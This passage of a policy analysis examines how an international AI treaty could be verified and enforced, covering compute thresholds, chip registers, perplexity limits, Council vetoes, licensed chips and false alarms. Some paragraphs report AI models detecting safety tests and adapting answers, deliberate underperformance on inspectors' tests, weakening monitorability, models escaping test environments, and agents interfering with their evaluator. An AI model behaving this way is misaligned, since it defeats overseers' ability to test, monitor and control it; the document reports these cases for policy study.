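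An accuser can also misuse a penalty for refusing an inspection. American agencies used weapons inspections to spy on Iraq, so any government would have grounds to suspect a request to see its most secret computers, and a rival could make such a request to provoke a refusal. This would be harder to do at declared data centres, where the treaty can specify which rooms inspectors may enter. Undeclared sites are more difficult. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would both have to approve a challenge inspection, so either could block one by voting against it, and there would be no refusal to penalise.

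A late declaration is even easier to establish, because it only requires checking whether the document arrived by the deadline. But a government with something to hide can file on time and leave a building out of the declaration. A penalty for lateness would therefore fall mostly on disorganised governments, and should probably be mild.

### Counting chips

Inspectors can detect diverted chips by checking serial numbers against a register. If a thief or smuggler took the chips, a government could claim that it was not responsible. The treaty can prevent that argument by holding each state responsible for every chip registered on its territory, except those whose theft it promptly reports.

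A small error in the chip register could hide a banned training run. Suppose a country has a million registered chips, each as fast as an H100, and inspectors ignore discrepancies of up to 0.1%. Then 1,000 chips could go missing without a penalty. Running at half their maximum speed, those chips would complete a banned training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 23 days. Inspectors would therefore have to investigate much smaller discrepancies, although a second count could resolve many of them before any penalty began.

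Chips might eventually report their own locations. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay in each reply would show roughly how far it was from that server. Scher and Thiergart explain that the chip would identify itself with a secret digital key. Anyone who extracted the key could make a different machine answer in the chip's place, so existing chips probably need better protection against tampering before they can be used this way.

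Chips that were never registered are harder to find. The MIRI draft's example of a cluster that needs monitoring is three servers in the same building, each with eight H100s. A satellite is unlikely to spot a cluster that small. The draft relies on supply-chain records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections.

Scher and Thiergart recommend focusing on chips and their supply chain rather than looking for secret buildings, because few companies make the chips and developers can increasingly split a training run across many sites. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or cameras would reveal a data centre on the seabed, and whether anyone could build one large enough to train a leading model.

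These searches would miss an unknown share of hidden clusters, but a physical inspection would produce few false positives. If inspectors count 24 H100s in an undeclared room, the finding is hard to dispute. High electricity use or an informer's tip is much weaker evidence, so it should lead to an inspection and not directly to a penalty.

### Was the training run too large?

The limit of 16 chips makes sense only in combination with the limits on training. The draft rates an H100 at 989 trillion operations a second. Chips seldom reach their maximum speed in practice, so suppose they manage half of it. Sixteen of them then perform

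16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 126 million seconds, or four years. A run of 10²² takes 15 days.

One unmonitored cluster is therefore of little use to a state that wants to exceed the upper limit. But the state could use it to pass 10²² FLOP, the point at which it needs approval, in just over two weeks without an inspector noticing. The draft also limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP, which the same 16 chips would reach in about five months. At small sites, enforcing those two lower limits would depend largely on honesty or informers.

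A state could also combine many small clusters. A hundred of them would finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 15 days if they lost no speed by working together, but slow links between sites would make the run take longer. The clusters would cost about $50 million at the 2025 prices quoted in the draft. The draft treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster, so combining them would be illegal, but inspectors would have to discover that the clusters were connected.

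At large monitored sites, inspectors need to work out what the chips are doing. One approach is to account for the chips' time, much as nuclear inspectors account for material. The operator records every job, and inspectors check the records to confirm that too little unexplained time remains for a banned run. A data centre with 10,000 H100s running at half speed performs about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, so a banned run of 10²⁴ operations would take about 8% of the month. Verifying 92% of the chips' time would be barely enough to rule one out. But a violator could spread the run over a year, and it would then take only 0.6% of the chips' time.

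*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent ways to check the register:

- Security features inside the chips log what they do.
- Devices on the cables copy the data that passes between chips.
- Sensors measure power use and other physical signs of activity.
- Staff report violations to a protected whistleblower programme.
- Inspectors interview staff.
- Governments use their intelligence agencies.

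The methods that rely on people are available now, but nobody knows how often they would work, since that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. The technical methods could be more precise, but according to the same study, determined states would probably get around them until researchers solve several problems. For example, inspectors could repeat part of a declared job to check the result, but both sides would need to trust the computers used for the check.

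*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that inspectors record all traffic in and out of a data centre as short, timestamped digital fingerprints. If the inspectors later became suspicious, the operator would have to show that the declared jobs matched the recorded traffic. The method is for known data centres and does not address how to find hidden ones.

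Inspectors could also limit what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A model answering questions sends out only text, which needs little capacity, while chips training a model across groups would have to exchange far more data. The setup would probably need only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors could check a cap on data flow without reading anyone's code.

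The MIRI limit may be too low for some of these tools. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers uses of thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running at half speed for two months would perform about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times the limit. Tools that could detect a run of that size might still miss one at the limit.

### Why compute limits age

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP will produce a better model in the future than it does today, because researchers keep finding ways to train more efficiently. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that pace, today's result from 10²⁴ FLOP would require only 10²² after

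log 100 / log 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

A developer could then match today's banned models in a run that needed no approval, using 16 chips for 15 days.

The parties could compensate by lowering the limits each year, and could even set the schedule in advance. But the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall too. If it also fell by a factor of three each year, it would drop from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Inspectors would then be responsible for computers that ordinary businesses and some individuals own.

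Progress also comes in jumps. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of average progress. A schedule based on the average would be badly wrong after a similar discovery.

Limits on training also miss some ways of improving a model. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that the same amount of computation improves a model more with some kinds of training than with others. Training a model to reason, for example, also lets it do better by working longer on each problem. The MIRI draft counts only the operations that change a model, so the computation used to run it doesn't count towards the limit.

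For these reasons, the draft also restricts research that could make AI more capable or help people evade the treaty. This obligation is the least suited to an automatic penalty. The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could try to track them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. That may work for now, but tracking experts will reveal less of the research if AI systems do more of it. Inspectors would also have to decide whether an idea about, say, organising data counts as banned research or as work on a permitted product.

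One part of the research ban could have a clear trigger, because it limits training runs above 10²² FLOP to methods on an approved list. If inspectors can read the code, they can establish that a run used an unlisted method without judging how dangerous the method is. But they would not see experiments on smaller runs, where researchers could develop the method first.

### Could a treaty limit capability directly?

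Since computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, drafters might prefer to limit capability itself. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that companies could use for shared safety standards. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A treaty could also adopt Pachocki's measure.

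Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Developers take a text that the model has not seen and split it into N tokens, which are words or parts of words. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity means better predictions, so a treaty would limit models by setting a minimum perplexity.

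The measure gives a single number, and OpenAI's figures go back to GPT-3.5. But it describes a model only as it stands after pretraining, when it has learned to predict text, and before developers use reinforcement learning to reward it for solving problems and completing tasks. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss was an excellent research tool but had three drawbacks as a limit.

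A limit on loss would miss progress from reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first even though it was the weaker model. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's graph puts GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 at similar levels, although almost three years separate them.

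Kaplan also argues that a company could make its loss look worse with almost no effort and without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text would be infinite. More subtly, the company could make the model assign half of its probability to nonsense. Every pᵢ would then halve and the perplexity would double, but the company could discard the nonsense and recover the original model.

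Auditors could catch tricks like these by reading the training code and data, and by briefly retraining the model to bring out abilities the company hid. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would probably notice the most blatant cases. But they also expect uncertainty about what counts as gaming, because a company might have good reasons to train its model on something other than predicting the next token. A state accused of gaming could therefore easily dispute the accusation.

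Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to make models behave in ways nobody intended. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has evidence linking flawed reinforcement learning environments to recent incidents.

Ivanov's study of reasoning models that anyone can download, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, suggests how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). If that applied everywhere, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure carries over to the leading companies, which would put more effort into reinforcement learning if it were the only way forward.

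Larsen and colleagues still support a limit, preferably alongside other measures, because it would slow development and the parties could improve it later. But they warn that companies would keep discovering better methods they weren't allowed to use, so anyone who broke the limit could catch up very quickly. In a treaty, the temptation to cheat would grow every year, so a penalty that was large enough at signing might be too small a few years later.

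Kaplan suggests also tracking what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. Some of this requires testing the models, which increasingly recognise tests. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines leading models before their release, has also found problems with monitoring. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual method, in which one AI reviews another's actions and written reasoning. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening,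 some faster than they had expected.

OpenAI was describing safety tests, and a model that recognises one does not necessarily change its answers. But a government trying to stay under a capability limit would want its model to do badly on inspectors' tests, and could train it to do so. That is easier if the model can tell when it is being tested.

Tests of a model's abilities err mainly by underestimating them. A model can hide an ability, but it can't easily fake one unless the answers have leaked into its training data. Inspectors therefore have good evidence of a violation if a model does something forbidden in a well-guarded test, but they learn little if it fails. A treaty could let a high score trigger a penalty without letting a low score clear the accused state. Inspectors would also need to know that they had tested the right model. Scher and Thiergart describe protected areas on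 chips that would run only code both sides had approved, but existing chips may not be secure enough to resist tampering by a government.

The test works only on a model that has already been trained. The MIRI draft aims to stop dangerous models before they exist, so it limits training.

### Are breaches of procedure better triggers?

Refused access and late declarations do better in the five tests than the violations that drafters most want to prevent. Older treaties provide similar evidence. Mauritania sent its missing data within days when it was about to lose its aid, and the EU fined Spain and Austria over false statistics but never fined a government for its deficit. But these duties were easy to fulfil, and a state hiding a large AI project would have much more to lose by granting access.

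Such a state would compare the penalty for refusing an inspection with the expected penalty for allowing one. Suppose an illegal cluster would bring a penalty of 100, in arbitrary units, and an inspection would find it 60% of the time. The expected penalty for allowing the inspection is then 60, so the state will refuse if the penalty for refusing is only 20. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a treaty could presume that a state which refuses to cooperate has broken the underlying rule, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Refusal could then carry the same penalty as the cluster.

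A penalty for keeping inspectors out would be hard on an innocent state protecting a military secret. Drafters could reduce the harm by making the penalty grow each day and end as soon as inspectors get in. But it would have to grow fast, because a state with 10,000 chips needs no more than about three days for a banned training run. A week's delay would be long enough to train the model and delete the records.

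The MIRI draft presumes that any unauthorised AI development above the limits it sets is an attempt to create superintelligence. Inspectors would not have to prove what the developer intended or how capable the model might become, but they would still need to establish that the training run took place.

Penalties for procedural violations, such as refusing an inspection, therefore work best at sites that inspectors already know about. If a state keeps a computing cluster secret, nobody asks to see it, so the state never has to refuse. Intelligence or an informer could partly solve this problem by giving inspectors grounds to demand a visit to an undeclared building. The state would then have to let them in or accept the penalty for refusing.

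This method does not help against a state that trains a banned model openly, since inspectors would have nothing to discover. It also would not work against a few researchers who used 16 permitted chips to find a much better training method. Inspectors who visited them would see a legal number of chips and have to judge from notes, code and interviews whether the work was banned.

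## Could an AI treaty commit its parties to enforcement that falls evenly?

If inspectors proved that a state had carried out a banned training run, someone would still have to act on the finding. As of December 2026, no treaty on advanced AI exists to settle who would do so. The United States and China, the two countries such a treaty would need most, have so far agreed to talk. In September they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to the official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

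Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), President Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

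Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The two leaders are due to meet once more in mid-December.

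Some AI companies want governments to do more, and in September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) links these calls to incidents in which unreleased models broke out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks.

### Two members, two vetoes

MIRI's draft treaty gives control to an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China, and the Council can act only when both agree. It approves inspections of suspected sites, sets the budget, and appoints and can dismiss the head of the technical body. Each member can also veto the technical body's decisions. Any party can request an inspection in another country, but the United States and China can each block inspections on their own soil. Even if one of them agreed to an inspection, it could still object to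 the inspectors, because the inspected state must approve the team.

Disputes go to the same Council. The accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation isn't good enough, the Council can find a violation. It may then order extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. All of these responses are discretionary, and a finding against the United States would need an American vote.

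No voting rule can fix this while the Council has two members. Consensus always lets the accused state block a response, and reverse consensus lets the accuser impose one. A rule between these two requires a third vote, either from another government or from a technical body that the Council can't overrule. The draft lets the Council expand, but new members would have vetoes too, so each could protect itself and its friends.

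The draft is much stricter about declared training. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP can't start until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved it in writing, so either country can stop the other's medium-sized runs without proving anything. This veto is probably the draft's best protection against favouritism. But a rival could abuse it by refusing every request, and it has no effect on undeclared runs.

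When the Council can't agree, the draft lets each country act on its own judgement. The technical body must pass everything it learns to the United States and China, which also run separate verification programmes with their intelligence agencies. Any party with "credible evidence" of a violation aimed at building superintelligence may then take what the draft calls Protective Actions. Except in an emergency, it should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. After that it may sabotage the project, seize chips or bomb the data centre. It must publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and the other parties promise not to retaliate.

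The Council reviews each action afterwards, but its decisions require consensus, so a country that bombed the wrong building could presumably veto any criticism of itself. Scher and colleagues argue that states would use force anyway if they feared superintelligence enough, and that stating the rules openly strengthens deterrence and may prevent misuse. That argument is fair when the target is a small country, but between the United States and China, a Protective Action could mean attacking a nuclear power, which may be too dangerous for the threat to be believable.

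### Brakes, markets and machines

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that the two governments agree on warning signs in advance. These might include a rapid rise in AI research that AI does on its own, increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, or an unusual jump in the use of computing power. If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching too fast for safeguards to keep up, developers would slow or pause specified steps.

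A pause of this kind involves no accusation, so governments have less reason to shield a friendly country from it. But most of the evidence would be inside companies, and people could argue for months about whether a model's behaviour was sophisticated. Only the use of computing power comes close to being a number that inspectors could check.

An even pause is also hard to define when one country is ahead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the gap is still that long and both countries pause on the same day, China stays six months behind for as long as the pause lasts. If both must instead stop at the same level of capability, the United States stops first and loses its lead. Each rule is formally even, but Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it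 permanently in second place, while Bessent says American labs need to keep their lead.

Goldstein and Salib want the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get China to agree to a mutual deal. One government would control this pressure to sign. The same threat could later serve as a penalty for breaking the treaty, but only if the United States stopped applying the pressure between the signing and the breach.

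Chip export controls, for example, give China no reason to comply with a treaty if they are already in force, and the US government tightened them in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. To turn them into a deterrent, the United States would have to relax them first and let them return after a finding, as the snapback did with sanctions on Iran. The threat would also work only if China wanted the chips. Bessent said the most advanced chip China could buy was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that China had ordered few of them while it built up its own industry.

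Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international organisation certify countries whose regulation of civilian AI met a common standard. Members would ban imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries and restrict exports of chips and other inputs to those countries. Each member would write the bans into its own law, so no council would vote on a penalty. Governments could still lobby over who got a certificate.

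The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, already publishes lists of countries with weak controls. In 2025 its blacklist was Iran, Myanmar and North Korea. The organisation suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist it, although Ukraine had asked for that. These cases suggest that it is easier to agree to exclude a country when its trade matters little to everyone else.

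Chips could enforce some limits themselves. Scher and colleagues mention two possibilities that they left out of the draft's articles. American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's data centres, letting either country permanently shut off the other's chips. Or new chips could run only while several parties kept approving their licences. Scher and colleagues present these mainly as ways to discourage withdrawal, but a licence could also lapse when a state turned inspectors away.

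A licence that expires seems safer than a kill switch, because a government could use a kill switch as a weapon in a dispute about something else, such as Taiwan. The licence would have to expire by default, because if the technical body had to decide to revoke it, the United States or China could veto the decision.

Finally, Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi proposed in 2025 that states use AI agents that refuse instructions to break a treaty. A government that relied on such agents for its research couldn't use them to hide a training run, and this limit would matter more as AI did more of the research. But other governments would have to check that the state had no other agents that would follow such instructions. They would also have to trust the agents that were supposed to refuse. Wagman describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which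 agents went beyond their assigned task and tried to interfere with the system that was evaluating them.

### Seventy-two hours at a locked gate

The differences between these designs are easiest to see in a single case. Suppose an informer reports that a data centre with 10,000 H100s is about to start a banned training run. When inspectors arrive, the government keeps them out for 72 hours, saying the building contains military secrets.

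At half speed, the chips perform 4.9 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. If the run starts when the gate closes, it reaches 10²⁴ FLOP after 56 hours. The MIRI draft gives a state 24 hours to open a suspected site, enough time to complete 43% of the run.

The data centre could be in the United States, in China or in Velda, the small state from the solvent example. At the prices in the draft, the chips would have cost Velda about $310 million.

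Three treaties might apply:

- Under the MIRI draft, the Council decides whether to inspect and what to do about a refusal.
- Under a reverse-consensus treaty, a technical body declares a violation once the gate has been shut for 24 hours. Twelve hours later, all parties stop selling chips and chipmaking equipment to the violator, unless every party agrees to reject the ban. It ends when the inspectors have finished their visit.
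- Under a hardware treaty, every chip needs a new licence each day, and the licences lapse if inspectors have no access.

| | United States | China | Velda |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Can veto the inspection and any finding | Can veto the inspection and any finding | Must open the gate if Washington and Beijing both insist |
| Reverse consensus | Ban starts at hour 36, but its suppliers may not apply it | Ban starts at hour 36, but adds less to existing controls | Ban starts at hour 36 and cuts off its supply |
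| Licensed chips | Site stops by hour 24 | Site stops by hour 24 | Site stops by hour 24 |

Under the MIRI draft, Velda's treatment depends on whether it has an ally on the Council. If it were an American ally, it could ask the United States to withhold approval, which would make Velda as safe from inspection as the United States itself. If it had no ally on the Council, then within the 24 hours officials would be watching the site and searching the cars that left it.

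A refusal at a declared data centre would be a clearer breach, because the draft requires states to let inspectors monitor those sites. Even so, the United States would have five days to explain the refusal, and the run would take less than half that time.

The reverse-consensus treaty produces the same finding in all three countries, but the ban depends on other governments to enforce it. Taiwan makes most of the world's leading AI chips and relies on American weapons for its defence. Its government would have a day and a half to decide whether to halt shipments to the United States, which would be much harder to cut off than Velda.

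The ban also wouldn't stop the training run in any of the three countries. The violator couldn't buy more chips, but the 10,000 already in the building would finish the run 20 hours after the ban began. The ban could still deter a government that expected to need new chips for years, but not one that thought a single run would give it a decisive advantage.

Only the licensed chips stop the run before it is complete. No country has to give up trade or risk an alliance, so the parties lose little by punishing a violator, even a great power. If the military secrets were real, the government would lose the use of one data centre until it let the inspectors in.

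Enforcement under the hardware treaty is less even over a longer period, because the United States and China could try to produce chips without locks and Velda could not. Chips already in use have no such licences, and a government that controls the building where chips are kept can spend years trying to remove a lock. Inspectors would therefore still have to count chips and watch the factories that make them.

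### Who could punish a leading power?

It may seem that the United States and China can each be punished only by the other. If so, an AI treaty is in effect a bargain between those two governments, and elaborate voting rules for everyone else make little difference.

Other countries have some power over both. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips, and manufacturers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply other essential parts. Governments have also pressured the United States together before, as when Congress repealed the Byrd Amendment after eight WTO members won the right to retaliate. But that dispute was about import duties, and in one about superintelligence, Washington would probably put far more pressure on its suppliers to ignore the ban. Each of them would lose a great deal by refusing.

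Third countries are more useful for supplying facts and votes than for imposing a heavy penalty. If officials from several neutral states ran the technical body, they could report that a gate was shut without having to stop any shipments, because the penalty would come through the licences. The difficulty is persuading two great powers to put locks on their own chips and let foreigners decide when the locks stay open.

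### Would release from the limits be a penalty?

The oldest way to enforce an agreement between equals is to release one side from its obligations when the other cheats. If China carried out a banned training run, the United States could resume such runs itself. No third country has to do anything, and each side can apply the remedy as easily as the other.

Whether this would deter a violation depends on how both governments see the race. Let h be the value of a violator's head start, r the harm a restarted race does to each side, and ℓ what the victim loses by staying within the limits while the violator ignores them. The threat deters if r is greater than h, and the victim will carry it out if r is less than ℓ. If h is 10 and ℓ is 30, for example, both conditions hold when r is between 10 and 30.

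| Cost of a restarted race (r) | What the victim does | What the violator gets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Resumes training | 10 − 5 = 5 | Cheats |
| 20 | Resumes training | 10 − 20 = −10 | Complies |
| 50 | Stays within the limits | 10 | Cheats |

Releasing the victim of a violation from its own treaty obligations deters violations only when the race that could follow looks dangerous but not catastrophic. A government that sees little danger in racing will accept a race in exchange for a head start. If the race looks catastrophic, the victim won't want to join it, and the violator knows this. Making the release automatic doesn't help in the catastrophic case, because the victim would be free to race but still wouldn't want to.

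Scher and colleagues think a race to superintelligence would leave everyone worse off, including the winner. If they are right, h is negative and no well-informed government would cheat. The treaty still needs enforcement because a government may not believe this, or may stop believing it if it falls behind.

Release also makes the original harm worse, because each side may end up with a banned model, and neither can be sure that the other has deleted its copy. The parties could limit the release to obligations that can be suspended without adding danger. For example, the victim might stop sharing inspection data or suspend the violator's right to approve its permitted training runs. These measures would be weaker, and the victim would still have to keep to its main limits, but the parties could later return to the treaty.

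### False alarms between nuclear powers

The MIRI draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If the United States and China each accepted 20 a year, and 1% of them wrongly appeared to confirm a violation, there would be a false alarm about every two and a half years. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last for decades if necessary, and over 20 years there would be about eight false alarms.

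An automatic penalty between these two countries therefore has to be one they could impose by mistake eight times without disaster, such as shutting down one data centre for a day rather than bombing it. In 1997, the US government took about two months to abandon its mistaken suspicion of a Russian nuclear test, and no treaty provided for action on "credible evidence" during that time.

Enforcement may have to begin quickly, because a run of 56 hours leaves no time for a commission of inquiry, but the first step need not be violent. A treaty could require the suspected state to stop the chips while it explained itself, and require the other side to wait a fixed number of days before taking any irreversible action.

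The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September could help here, if they decide what it is for. Access might be refused because of a fire, a cyberattack or an AI agent that the operators have lost control of, and a message within a few hours could keep the other government from assuming the wrong reason. The channel would work less well if one government lied. The two could start by listing refused access as a reportable incident, which would commit neither of them to a penalty.

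### What smaller states would be asked to accept

The two leading powers can't solve the problem by themselves. Scher and colleagues expect a deal between those powers without global enforcement to last only until the next closest developer catches up, probably in a couple of years. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) adds that dangerous capabilities may need less computing power over time, so more actors could break an agreement. It uses the term "enforcement breaking point" for the level of computation at which a policy stops being effective.

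In one respect, the MIRI draft offers smaller states better terms than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did. That treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, whereas the draft's limits on training also apply to the United States and China. But those two countries control enforcement. They can stop Velda's permitted training runs and amend the treaty without Velda's vote. Other parties may recommend amendments, but the Council can ignore them.

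Many governments might sign anyway. The MIRI draft denies large groups of chips to countries that stay out, and Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to bring in nearly everyone by offering members benefits and, if necessary, imposing sanctions. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty attracted 191 parties despite its unequal terms, but India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built nuclear weapons. The draft also acknowledges that countries with substantial economies or armed forces will join only if it suits them, and some would probably demand seats on the Council.

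A treaty that bound only the smaller states would be much harder to defend. The United States and China could impose one without anyone's consent by controlling who gets chips. But Velda would give up its own ambitions and get no protection from the developers most likely to build something dangerous. The nuclear powers at least promised to share peaceful technology and to negotiate about disarmament. The equivalent here would be access to useful AI models and a fixed date on which the leaders' own limits began.

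Middle powers may be able to ask for better terms before a treaty exists. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails, but that it needs the support of the United States and China. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan have more to bargain with because the United States and China both need their products.

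Such countries could insist that no state vote on an inspection of itself, and that the technical body publish every refusal within a day. They could also insist that American and Chinese chips require the same licences as everyone else's. Velda still couldn't penalise the United States for a violation, but the United States would have to either admit inspectors or lose the use of its own data centre. Trump and Xi would first have to want such a treaty. At their November meeting, Xi called for coordination on safety while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).
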